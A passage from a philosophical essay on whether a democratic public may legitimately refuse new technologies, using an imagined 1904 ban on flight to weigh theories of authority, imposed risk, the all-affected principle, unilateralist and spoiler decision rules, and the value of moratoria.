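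Nobody in 1904 could have known that the ban was a mistake. On the cruder view that a decision has authority only when it is correct, the ban would still have been void from the start, and the sheriff would have had to predict how aviation would turn out before deciding whether to enforce it.

Raz's test can also give different answers for different people. The ban might bind a banker who knows nothing about flight but not the Wrights, who know more about it than the voters do. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, calls such exceptions "authority gaps" and suggests that democracies may have fewer of them if a law's democratic origin can itself give people a duty to obey. The gap may also be smaller than the Wrights would think, because the reasons that apply to them include the danger to people on the ground, and an inventor who badly wants to fly is not the best judge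 of that danger.

Rondel objects that nobody can verify whether democracies decide better than the alternatives, and that reasonable people disagree about which results are good. Darwall (2011) argues in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that better results are the wrong kind of reason for authority. A man who ignores a neighbor's excellent stock tips may be foolish, but he hasn't disobeyed anyone. Raz partly answers this in *The Problem of Authority* by limiting authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. People may be entitled to mismanage their own savings, but a machine that could crash into someone else's house is a better candidate for a rule. This limit helps with the stock-tip case but doesn't answer Rondel's objection.

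Anyone who uses this account against the public also has to apply it to whoever would decide instead. The fifth premise covers everyone who decides, and an inventor who flies a dangerous machine over a town has made a decision for the people below, even though the inventor gives no orders and so doesn't need authority in Raz's sense. If one wrong refusal disqualified the public, the mistake of approving leaded gasoline would disqualify both the firms that made it and the experts who cleared it.

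A defender of the argument can answer that inventors and agencies make fewer mistakes than voters, which is probably true in some fields. But the defender has to show this for each field, and a single success such as the airplane isn't enough evidence.

### Why knowing better is not enough

Even if experts decide better, it doesn't follow that they have the right to decide for everyone else. Estlund calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and objects, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows much more than a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

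Estlund's main example is religion. Suppose one religion is true, so that its followers know best how everyone should live. If knowledge brought authority, they would have the right to rule everyone else, including people who sincerely doubt that religion. Estlund thinks that even a pope who had direct knowledge of God's will could not rightly coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. In his view, a justification for political power has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Many qualified views are mistaken, but some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one race has a right to rule the others.

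In 1904, someone who wanted to leave flight to the experts would have had trouble identifying them. Newcomb, the skeptic, was one of the most famous scientists in the country, while the Wrights made bicycles and had not finished high school, so a sensible citizen could easily have trusted Newcomb.

The objection is weaker where almost everyone agrees on who the experts are. Few people doubt that metallurgists can tell whether a turbine blade will crack. But even there, the legislature gives regulators their power by law and can take it back. The objection also doesn't answer Jason Brennan's complaint that incompetent voters wrong the people they decide for. It means only that someone who has proved the voters incompetent still has to show why anyone else may rule them. Good results don't settle that question in practice either. Abiri points out that social media made it far easier for people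 to publish and organize, yet the public still questioned why a handful of companies should set the rules for speech.

### Fallible procedures that beat a coin toss

Estlund's own account, epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means concerned with knowledge), combines fairness with a tendency to make correct decisions. It holds that a law has authority and legitimacy if it comes from a procedure with that tendency. The procedure must do better than chance, and at least as well as any other procedure acceptable to all qualified points of view. It doesn't have to be the most accurate procedure, and the particular law doesn't have to be correct.

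His model is the jury. When a jury convicts an innocent person after a proper trial, the jailer may not unlock the cell, and when it acquits a guilty one, the neighbors may not take revenge. The verdict binds them even though it is wrong, but only because evidence, cross-examination and deliberation make trials fairly reliable. If the court chose its verdicts at random, it is hard to see why a jailer should obey them.

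The 1904 ban is mistaken but still binding, like a wrongful conviction after a good trial. Suppose national votes get such questions right 60 percent of the time, and a panel of engineers would get 75 percent right, but citizens reasonably disagree about which engineers belong on the panel. The vote still has authority, because it is more accurate than a coin toss or any other generally acceptable procedure. Estlund says this authority must have limits but doesn't try to locate them. In his example, an unfair tax is binding as long as it leaves people enough for a decent life. A law that leaves Americans traveling as they did in 1903 is probably well within such limits.

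Under normative consent, the losers should accept the decision because it would be wrong to refuse to live under the system that made it. A world without public courts would be a disaster, so it would be wrong to reject a decent jury system, and Estlund argues that it would also be wrong to reject a decent democracy.

An obvious objection is that voters may not be decent judges. Estlund puts his hopes in citizens reasoning together rather than in Condorcet's theorem, because people with a systematic prejudice can easily do worse than a coin flip. As for surveys showing how little voters know, he replies that parents also do badly when pollsters ask them about raising healthy and educated children, and that it would be rash to conclude that they can't make good decisions. He adds that a moral standard isn't false just because people are unlikely to meet it. That defends his theory, but if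 real voters are too selfish and uninformed to meet the standard, then by his own reasoning their decisions lack the authority he describes.

The argument from history could have some force here, because voters might do better than chance on laws in general but worse than chance on machines that few of them have seen. Estlund's account does not specify how narrowly to define the class of decisions. If new technologies are a class of their own, and voters are systematically too afraid of them, a public veto over technology would be illegitimate even in a healthy democracy. But someone would have to show that voters are too afraid, and people who study a technology before giving their opinion don't seem to reject it automatically. The ban on flight would be one piece of evidence about how well voters decide, and it could not by itself deprive them of authority.

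### Changing the vote

The imaginary vote is about as favorable to the public as a vote can be. The table shows how changing one condition affects the vote's legitimacy on each account. Most entries are inferences, since none of these philosophers was writing about a ban on aircraft.

| Change | Consent | Fair procedure (Christiano) | Good results (Raz) | Epistemic proceduralism (Estlund) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
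| Voters are uninformed | Still binds those who agreed to majority rule | Still binds, unless someone silenced the other side | Lost for anyone who would judge better alone | Lost if such votes are no better than a coin toss |
| Nobody can repeal the ban | Lost for people who come of age later | Lost once a later majority wants repeal | Lost once the mistake is clear | Lost as evidence arrives that voters cannot use |
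| The ban also covers France | Lost at once in France | Lost in France without fair negotiation | Binds the French if they would do better by obeying | Lost at once in France |
| The ban also silences research | Still binds those who knowingly accepted such a power | Lost when it forbids publication | Lost if ignorance does more harm than the research would | Lost when voters can no longer learn from experience |

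An uninformed vote is the most realistic variation, because in 1904 hardly anyone believed that the Wrights had flown. It also brings out the sharpest disagreement between Christiano and Estlund. For Christiano, uninformed citizens are still equals, while for Estlund an uninformed electorate is like a jury that slept through the trial. Estlund's view seems more plausible when the decision can seriously harm people who voted the other way. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes handing some decisions about AI to citizens in stages, and similarly warns that if participants are uninformed, making their decision binding could tie everyone to a poor one.

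Whether a ban can be repealed matters on all four accounts, though for different reasons. Someone born in 1904 would have turned 21, then the voting age, in 1925. If nobody could lift the ban, that person would have no say over flight, while the decision of voters who had since died would still stand. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's equal say. Locke held that parents cannot bind their children by agreement. On Estlund's account, an unrepealable ban is like a conviction that no court may reopen, whatever new evidence turns up. Each year of safe flying in France would make the 1904 vote a less reliable guide, but Americans could not act on what they had learned.

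In practice, some bans are harder to repeal than others. Austria's constitutional ban on nuclear fission takes a two-thirds majority in parliament to change, so if 60 percent of legislators wanted reactors, the other 40 percent could stop them. Christiano accepts that courts may sometimes overrule a majority to protect basic rights, but a ban on one kind of power station hardly seems like a basic right. A repeal can also come too late to achieve much, as it might in Germany, which has begun to demolish its reactors.

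A moratorium avoids most of this trouble, and Ovadya and colleagues allow for similar limits on citizens' binding decisions about AI. In 1904, voters could have banned powered flight for five years, or until a pilot had made 100 flights abroad without hurting anyone on the ground. The ban would have ended around 1909, and the mistake would have been small.

The same reasoning applies to approvals. Parliament can legalize leaded fuel one year and ban it the next, but nobody can undo children's exposure to lead in the meantime. If a refusal is less legitimate because later citizens can't undo it, then an approval is also less legitimate when they can't undo its effects.

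Suppose next that Americans try to impose their ban on France, with the navy threatening any port that receives aircraft parts. The French took no part in the vote, and Christiano considers conquest a clear case of treating people as inferiors. He thinks countries should influence each other through negotiation between representative governments, so a fairly negotiated treaty against flight could bind both. He also thinks outsiders should respect what a democracy decides for itself, so a French pilot would have had some reason not to fly over New York. Estlund reaches a similar result by comparing states to court districts, in which people owe obedience to their local system. Only on Raz's account could the American vote bind the French without their participation, if obeying it would help them act on reasons they already had. It would not have helped them here, because the ban was a mistake.

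A ban on research could mean a ban on building test machines or a ban on publishing results, and a ban on publishing is much harder to defend. Christiano counts freedom of expression among the core liberal rights, so on his account a law against printing the Wrights' wind-tunnel figures would lack authority even if nearly everyone had voted for it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in proposing vetoes over military uses of AI that would cover transfer and deployment, "not inquiry or publication". The results account protects publication less, because publishing some findings, such as a recipe for a deadly virus, might do more harm than withholding them.

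A ban on publication would also make the power to repeal nearly useless. Americans could still vote on the ban every year, but if they could not read about gliders, engines or the flights in France, they would have little more evidence than they had in 1904.

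## Who is entitled to refuse: imposed risk and the freedom to invent

A fair vote binds people only on matters that the voters are entitled to settle. If Dayton, Ohio, had held a fair vote in 1904 on what Orville Wright should eat for breakfast, he could have ignored the result. Supporters of a public veto therefore have to explain why other people's inventions are the public's business. They usually argue that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their agreement.

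Hardly anyone disputes that, in extreme cases, imposing a risk on someone can wrong them without harming them. A man who puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire. If flying an untested machine over a town is at all similar, the people below have a complaint before anything falls on them, and a veto lets them act on it in time to prevent harm.

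### If everyone could refuse every risk

But almost everything people do puts somebody at risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of harm must be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. If no chance is small enough, each person can forbid nearly everything others do. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) that one neighbor could then stop another from driving in town, the other could stop the first from heating a house with coal, and everyone would live in "a society of stalemates".

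The natural fix of letting people refuse only large risks requires a limit, and it is hard to say where to set it. One could multiply the probability of a harm by its size and call the act a violation when the result passes the limit. Nozick replies that, in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is worth $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone is also worth a penny. Burning wood next door for a winter would probably exceed a one-penny limit, and any higher limit looks arbitrary. Many acts that are each too minor to worry about can also be frightening together, though no single person is responsible for the fear.

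Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, suggests understanding risk in terms of how abnormal events would have to be for a harm to happen, rather than how probable the harm is. Nothing abnormal has to happen for the revolver to fire, whereas a careful driver usually kills someone only if something goes wrong that calls for an explanation. This test works well for everyday cases but is less helpful with technology. A reactor melts down only after a series of strange failures, so by this test it might hardly count as a risk, even though its neighbors fear those failures.

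Hansson assumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and asks what can override it. The main candidates are payment, a fair exchange of risks, the agreement people would have given if asked, and the agreement of a majority.

### What could override the right

Nozick finds several faults in the view that people may impose risks on others as long as they pay for the damage, which is roughly how *Causby* settled the matter of low flights. Suppose a stranger tells a woman that he may break her arm next month and will give her $2,000 if he does. Even if $2,000 would fully make up for a broken arm, she will spend the month afraid, and nobody will pay her for that. Nor will anybody pay the other people who hear about such threats and worry that they are next.

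Compensation can also divide the gains unfairly. Say an airline would pay up to $50,000 a year to fly low over a house, and the family would accept anything above $2,000. If they had to bargain first, they would probably settle somewhere in between. If the airline may fly first and then pay only for the damage, it keeps the $48,000 difference.

People who are killed also cannot be compensated afterward. Nozick suggests partly fixing this by letting people sell their right to a payout while they are alive. Someone with a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in an accident that pays $5 million could sell the right for up to $500. Everyone at risk would then get something, though those who die would still have received far less than full compensation. The scheme also requires a builder who can pay. A company worth $1 billion cannot cover a $100 billion disaster, so it would be risking other people's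 money as well as its own.

**Fair exchange.** I may drive near you because you may drive near me. Hansson reaches his version of this idea by trying out five rules, each meant to fix a fault in the one before. A person may be put at risk only if:

1. The total benefits outweigh the risk. This lets a factory poison its neighbors as long as the rest of the country gains enough.
2. She herself gains more than she risks. This would stop most traffic, because strangers' driving does nothing for her.
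3. She gains overall from an arrangement in which several people bear the same risk. This permits driving, but not trades between different kinds of risk.
4. She gains from a whole social system of risks. She may live near a factory whose product she never buys, and buy from a factory near someone else.
5. That system is also fair. This rules out a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society.

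Hansson settles on the fifth rule as a preliminary proposal. It is much more attractive than adding up costs and benefits, but it applies to a whole system, while a veto is usually about one new technology. Someone who gains a lot from hospitals, electricity and trains would still gain from the system after a new technology made her slightly worse off. The rule could therefore allow almost any single technology, unless adding it would be unfair.

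Exchanging risks also works worst when a technology is new. In 1910 a few people flew and everyone underneath bore the risk, with no prospect of imposing a similar risk on the pilots. Nozick makes a similar point about the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people let one another impose normal risks of death, which is that children who die from those risks never get their turn to benefit.

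**Hypothetical consent.** Perhaps a risk is acceptable if people would have agreed to it under fair conditions. Hansson objects that people follow different rules for dealing with uncertainty. Imagine a technology with a 99 percent chance of doubling everyone's income and a 1 percent chance of ruining everyone. The philosopher John Rawls thought that people choosing the basic rules of their society would compare the worst outcomes, a rule that would lead them to refuse this technology. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would compare the average outcomes, which would lead them to accept it unless ruin was more than 99 times as bad as doubled income was good. Reasonable people could follow either rule, and so could disagree about whether to accept the risk. A company that wants to go ahead can also easily persuade itself that everyone would have agreed.

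Majority rule replaces millions of individual vetoes with one collective veto, so a single farmer can no longer ground an airline. But people who are outvoted have not agreed to the risk. If 60 percent of a town works at a chemical plant and the other 40 percent lives downwind of it, a vote to keep the plant open lets the workers accept the risk on behalf of the people downwind.

The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that democracy itself limits what majorities may do to people's lives, liberty and property. If we count votes partly to protect those interests, we cannot consistently let a vote override them. Large-scale agreement is also getting harder to reach. Levinson and Pozen argue in *Disconsents* (2026) that political polarization has put pressure on American law to accept weaker forms of consent or do without it.

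If 60 percent of the public approve a dangerous technology, the other 40 percent have to live with the danger. If the majority refuses it instead, the minority loses the use of it, which may be a serious loss but does not expose them to the technology's risks. The right against imposed risk therefore supports a public power to veto technologies better than it supports a public power to approve them for everyone.

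People still have the right when it is overridden. *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (Hansson and Peterson, 2001) lists duties that remain for those who impose risks, including compensating people, communicating with them, reducing the danger and continuing to study it. By that standard, the Federal Aviation Administration met some of its duties in Oklahoma City when it measured the effects of its sonic booms, but it should also have talked to residents before it started.

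### Who counts as affected

If a majority can decide for everyone, it matters who gets to vote. The all-affected principle would include everyone with interests at stake. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulfur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get milder weather and others get worse storms. Even if every American voted for the project, people in the countries with worse storms would have no say.

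The political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find. He then worried about a remark by a friend in Latin America, who had said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections.

Goodin accepts that conclusion and goes further. Whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the eligible voters in advance. When Austria voted on the Zwentendorf reactor, for example, only a yes would have exposed people in neighboring Czechoslovakia to some risk of an accident. To avoid this circularity, Goodin includes everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect, which gives nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

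He doesn't mind including people with nothing at stake, because he assumes that people vote according to their interests, so those with no interest in the outcome would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. This is hard to believe about new technologies. People often have strong opinions about things that will never affect them, and the votes of a billion people who merely find a machine distasteful would not cancel out.

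A narrower reading has other problems. If people earn a vote by having something at stake, then those with more at stake might deserve more votes, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out. A family under a flight path might get ten votes and an occasional passenger one. The principle can also exclude people. For example, a voter in Montana might have no say over a reactor in Florida.

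A rival principle gives the vote to everyone a law binds. It works badly in the sulfur case, because a law that permits launches from Texas doesn't bind anyone in Bangladesh. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) concludes that the all-affected principle must supplement this one.

Foreigners could have a say without a world election, which is not coming soon. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin suggests that people abroad might vote only on the kinds of law that regularly affect them, much as federal systems divide subjects between levels of government. Treaties are a weaker substitute because they give a say to governments, some of them unelected.

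Future generations are harder to include because they don't exist yet, which makes them, in Goodin's phrase, "ontologically disenfranchised." Parents can speak for their children, but this works less well for more distant descendants. With two children each and a new generation every 30 years, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation. (Goodin mistakenly gives 256.) Nobody can be expected to look after 1,024 strangers, each of whom has 1,023 other ancestors in the same position. Goodin would instead limit what today's majorities may do, perhaps with a commissioner who complains when a government neglects its duties to the future.

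In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö tries to avoid the problem by denying that we can affect people several generations away. A familiar reason for this view is that our choices change who will be born, so those people could not have existed if we had chosen otherwise. But if stored nuclear waste leaks in 2400, it will poison whoever is there, and it seems odd that they should have no claim on us just because our choices affected who was born.

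Opponents of a veto can speak for future generations, as its supporters often do. In 1904, a commissioner representing future generations might have been the strongest opponent of a permanent ban on flight.

### What a majority may not forbid

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the classic defense of liberty against majorities. Under his harm principle, society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. Disapproval is not enough, however many people share it. One of Mill's examples was Spain, where most people thought non-Catholic worship offended God and the law forbade it in public.

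Mill also attacked temperance campaigners who claimed a right to legislate whenever other people's drinking invaded their "social rights". He answered that such a right would entitle everyone to perfect behavior from everyone else and could justify any restriction. The public would be claiming a similar right if it could refuse a machine for making society worse without saying whom it harms or how.

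Mill offers inventors less protection than they might hope. He counted "damage, or probability of damage" as possible grounds for interference, so a risk can be enough. He also regarded selling goods to the public as a social act, which society may in principle control, and thought the case for free trade rested on different grounds from the case for personal liberty. But he did not think every loss justifies a restriction. Someone who wins a competition hurts the losers, and society rightly allows it. The candle makers whom electric light put out of business suffered a real loss, but on Mill's view that gave them no right to block the new technology.

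A refusal can also do harm. Mill thought that society should hold people responsible for doing harm as a rule, and for failing to prevent it only as an exception. Voters who ban a gene therapy do more than fail to help, because they stop a doctor who wants to give it and a patient who wants to take it. They therefore need a better reason than unease.

The blogger Andy Masley applies a similar idea to artificial intelligence in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?* (2026). In what he calls pluralist democracy, people with very different beliefs share control of the government without forcing one view of the good life on everyone. In homogenizing democracy, people assume that the good majority already holds the right values, and they use the state to make everyone else go along.

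Masley imagines a town that is 80 percent Catholic and 10 percent Muslim, where the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. If residents vote on everything anyone builds, the mosque probably won't get built, because most of them think Islam is a false religion. Similarly, if a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and a quarter don't care, he thinks it would be "obviously wrong" to ban it on those grounds.

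One reader objected that many ordinary voters wouldn't find a ban on fast food ridiculous. That is probably true, but it shows only that voters may not accept Masley's limit on their power, which is one reason to have such a limit. A bigger problem is that his mosque example leaves out risk, since the mosque puts nobody in the town in danger.

### Where a technology stops resembling the mosque

Suppose a man uses a program on his own laptop to write birthday poems for his friends, and 80 percent of his town finds this soulless. Local poets may lose some commissions, but they are in the same position as the candle makers. The laptop uses a little electricity, as a kettle does. A ban would rest on taste, and the town has no more right to impose one than to vote on the mosque.

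Some products that people use at home are harder cases. Some people use a social network only because everyone else does, and would pay to have everybody quit. Mill considered a similar problem with Sunday work. If everyone worked on Sundays, he wrote, people would do seven days' work for six days' wages, so the law might guarantee a shared day of rest. The workers would be asking for a rule that they wanted for themselves, which is different from forbidding someone else's poems. But a minority that likes the network would still lose something if everyone had to quit.

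A data center is an intermediate case, because its fans, water use and power lines can burden the neighbors. Masley thinks data centers do no more harm to their neighbors than normal industries do, and suspects that many complaints are a cover for disapproval of AI. One test is whether the town would apply the same rule to something it likes. If it limits noise at night, the limit should also cover church bells and the bottling plant. A higher electricity bill is a weaker complaint, since a growing suburb also raises demand for power.

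If the data center meets every limit and the town still says no, the vote looks more like the one on the mosque, though only in part. Freedom of worship is a basic right, and Muslims in the town need somewhere nearby to pray. A company has no comparable claim to one particular field, and its customers can use a data center hundreds of miles away. Towns also routinely keep warehouses and factories out of residential areas. A local refusal therefore seems defensible even for fairly weak reasons, as long as the company can build elsewhere.

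Neighbors should not have to prove harm before they can refuse. Hansson explains that studies of disease in human populations can reliably detect an increase in risk only if it is about 10 percent or more. If a disease kills one person in ten, a chemical could therefore kill one additional person in a hundred without anyone being able to tell. Yet the risks usually proposed as small enough to ignore are around one in 100,000 or one in a million. A rule of "no refusal without proof" could let through dangers a thousand times larger than people normally accept.

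Neighbors who refuse a project don't always owe the builder compensation, either. Nozick thinks that society may have to compensate someone with epilepsy whom it forbids to drive, because not driving is a serious disadvantage and that person might never have hurt anyone. But he doesn't think a manufacturer is owed compensation when its neighbors reject a very risky process. A company that has already built its plant with official permission, as the owners of Zwentendorf had, seems to me to have a better claim to compensation than one that has only drawn up plans.

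The most extreme cases are technologies that could kill people everywhere. Imagine a company that wants to release a virus that spreads by itself and vaccinates people against a common disease. Independent biologists think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that it will mutate and kill everyone. With about eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is about eight million. If the virus did kill everyone, the company couldn't compensate anyone. And people who didn't want to take part couldn't avoid the virus by staying home.

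Masley's argument supports a veto here, and he accepts this. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbors have nuclear weapons, and that they may demand unusual measures against the gravest risks from AI. In the virus case, the company is the one imposing its view of a worthwhile risk on people who disagree.

But the size of a feared disaster cannot justify a veto by itself. Masley's Catholics believe that the mosque's religion sends people to hell, and if they are right, that is worse than any virus. The biologists' case is different because people of any faith can examine their evidence, repeat their experiments and argue about the probability of disaster. They may still disagree about whether it is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, and the public will have to decide without being sure.

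It is also unclear which public should decide. Voters in the company's home country could not consent on behalf of the billions of people elsewhere whom the virus might kill. They could stop the release at home, leaving people who wanted the vaccine with a real grievance, but they could not stop a laboratory in another country from making the virus.

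## How different rules for refusal go wrong

A public veto can mean letting a majority, any one country, or any one landowner stop a technology. These rules lead to very different mistakes, even when the people using them are equally well informed. For example, if a treaty required every country's approval before anyone released a self-spreading vaccine virus, a single government could deprive the whole world of a vaccine that worked.

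### Five countries and one decision

Suppose five neighboring countries are considering whether to release mosquitoes with a gene drive, an alteration that nearly all of an insect's offspring inherit instead of the usual half. The mosquitoes could end malaria in the region or damage its wildlife, and they would spread across borders. Each country wants what is best for the whole region, studies the question independently, and correctly judges whether a release would do more good than harm about 69 percent of the time.

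If all five countries have to approve, a good release goes ahead only when all five judge it correctly, which happens about 16 percent of the time (0.69 to the fifth power). If any one country may go ahead on its own, the region avoids a bad release only when all five judge it correctly, so a bad release goes ahead about 84 percent of the time.

| Countries that must approve | Chance that a good release goes ahead | Chance that a bad release goes ahead |
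|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.7% | 84% |
| Any two | 97% | 49% |
| Any three (a majority) | 83% | 17% |
| Any four | 51% | 3% |
| All five | 16% | 0.3% |

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the problem in the top row. When any one of several parties can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone, even if nobody is selfish or biased toward acting. In the paper's model, each party's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve, and a party acts if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single party wrongly goes ahead 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one party does so is about 50 percent with four parties and 97 percent with 20. The 69 percent in the example corresponds to a true value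 half a standard deviation from zero.

Many people in Australia could have introduced wild rabbits in the 1850s, and in 1859 the grazier Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that technology keeps giving individuals and small groups more power to affect everyone else. If so, more and more people will be in Austin's position.

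The bottom row shows the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling. When any one party can block a project, the most pessimistic party decides whether it goes ahead. Their examples include treaties that take effect only if every signatory ratifies them, and the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution (though some vetoes reflect national interests rather than honest mistakes).

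If courts had taken the old maxim about owning the sky literally, each landowner would have had a spoiler's veto over aviation. Suppose a route crossed 1,000 properties, and each owner cared only about the common good and judged a good airline correctly 99 percent of the time. The chance that all of them would approve it is about 1 in 23,000. Majority rule avoids this problem. Among the five countries, it lets through more good releases and fewer bad ones than a single country deciding alone would.

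This result, like Condorcet's jury theorem, holds only if countries make their mistakes independently and are right more often than not. If all five relied on the same study and were right or wrong together, every rule would let through 69 percent of good releases and 31 percent of bad ones.

Parties who can't hold a vote can still reduce the problem through restraint. Under one set of assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues find that if four parties can each act alone, each should do so only when it estimates the value to be at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, similarly objects to treating the curse as a problem for all agents, however rational. The same restraint works for vetoes. If each of the five countries blocked a release only when it estimated the value to be more than one standard deviation below zero, a good release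 would go ahead 71 percent of the time instead of 16 percent, but a bad one would go ahead 16 percent of the time instead of 0.3 percent.

The result of a vote also depends on who takes part. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to carry out a project may favor it, because people who thought it a bad idea never developed the ability.

They also consider a historical objection to their advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries would have outvoted. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. They answer the objection first by saying that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, which is the selection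 effect again, and second by saying that people in the past were perhaps too deferential, so a bias toward acting alone made up for it. The second answer is plausible for scholars who had to defy the Church, but less so for scientists today, who win prizes for being first.

### The price of agreement

The table leaves out the effort of reaching a decision. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person weighing two costs when choosing a decision rule for a group of *N* people. External costs are the harms the person expects from others' decisions. These fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero when it requires everyone to. Decision-making costs are the time and bargaining it takes to get agreement, and these rise with the number required. The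 best rule requires the agreement of *K* people, where *K* minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Bargaining gets much harder when almost everyone must agree, because nobody is replaceable. Suppose an air route is worth $1 million to an airline and would do $1,000 of damage to each of 100 farms. Everyone could come out ahead, since the total damage is only $100,000. But if every farmer must agree and each asks for $20,000, the airline would have to pay $2 million, so it drops the route. If the airline needs only 80 farmers to agree, anyone who asks for too much risks getting nothing, and most will probably settle for something closer to $1,000. The other 20 may then have to put up with the planes unpaid.

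*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, concedes that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if all that matters is the time and effort it takes to reach a decision. But the more a decision could harm someone, the more time and effort it is worth spending to get agreement. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of zoning boards, which may need the consent of nearly all the neighbors before they let an owner put land to a new use.

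In the five-country example, suppose half of all proposed releases are good and worth 100 each, while the rest do 200 of harm each. If we ignore bargaining, majority rule gives the best average result. If a bad release does 1,000 of harm, it is better to require four approvals, and once the harm is somewhat above 1,100, it is best to require all five. A rule that blocks most good technologies can therefore be sensible if the bad ones are harmful enough.

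Unanimity also means different things depending on what happens when people fail to agree. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes a rule that lets any number of people go ahead if they agree from one that requires the whole community to authorize every action. An inventor and a willing customer could go ahead under the first rule, but any of their neighbors could veto them under the second.

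A proposal for controlling AI chips has the same problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules agreed among major states. If every state must approve a new restriction, the state most willing to take risks decides how strict the rules are. But the rules also expire, perhaps every three months, and the chips lock if nobody renews them. If renewal needed every state's approval, any one state could shut the chips down everywhere. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules. They also note that some people might want each state to be able to shut the chips down, on the grounds that AI development could endanger everyone and so needs everyone's consent.

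### What waiting is worth

A moratorium lets people put off the decision until they know more. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be worth +100 or −200, and the harm can't be undone. Going ahead now is worth −50 on average, half of 100 minus half of 200. A permanent ban is worth 0. During a moratorium, people would learn whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, but the delay would use up 30 percent of the benefit. Half the time they would go ahead and get 70, and half the time they would reject it and get 0, so waiting is worth +35 on average.

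The ranking changes if people can stop the harm after losing only 20. Going ahead is then worth half of 100 minus half of 20, or +40.

| Choice | Nobody can undo the harm | People can stop the harm at a loss of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | −50 | +40 |
| Wait and find out | +35 | +35 |
| Ban permanently | 0 | 0 |

Waiting can be best even when the technology is a good bet. If the chance that it is good were 80 percent and nobody could undo the harm, going ahead would be worth +40, but waiting would be worth +56. Going ahead would be better only if that chance were above about 87 percent. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, likewise draws on the principle that a firm should generally want more than a positive expected return before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff.

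The moratorium is worth this much because it is certain to reveal the answer. If it taught people nothing, they would face the same bad gamble afterwards, and their best option would be a ban, which has a value of 0. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, makes this point about slowing down AI. Extra time helps only if safety research produces better protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is. In Gan's main scenario, the final model is about 57 times more dangerous than a proposed limit allows. Researchers would need at least 17 months to close that gap, even with all of a laboratory's computing power. If their work were half as productive, they would need twice as long. A pause also doesn't remove the danger from models already in use.

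Some effects of a technology appear only when people use it, so a small trial may be better than a moratorium. If a trial in a tenth of the country takes as long as the moratorium and reveals whether the technology is good or bad, a bad technology does 20 of harm and a good one is worth 73, which is the 70 it would be worth after a moratorium plus a tenth of the benefit lost by waiting. The trial is worth +26.5 on average, less than a moratorium that reveals the answer but much more than one that doesn't. Such a trial works for a new kind of taxi, but not for a virus that spreads by itself, because the virus would not stay in the trial area.

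People must also be able to act on what they learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* notes that a delayed decision counts as a real option only if there is a meaningful choice to make later. If legislators had only a 40 percent chance of lifting the moratorium after good news, the moratorium would be worth +14 instead of +35. This is a good reason to give a moratorium an end date, so that extending it requires a new vote.

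Countries can also wait for one another. If Americans in 1904 had banned flight until a pilot made 100 safe flights abroad, they would have depended on the French to fly. If every country had adopted the same rule, nobody would have made the 100 flights. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) explains that early adopters give everyone else useful information, so people who are free to wait and watch may wait too long.

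Refusing a technology doesn't always keep options open. In climate policy, for example, waiting usually means letting emissions continue, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could soon pass a tipping point.

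### Learning too late

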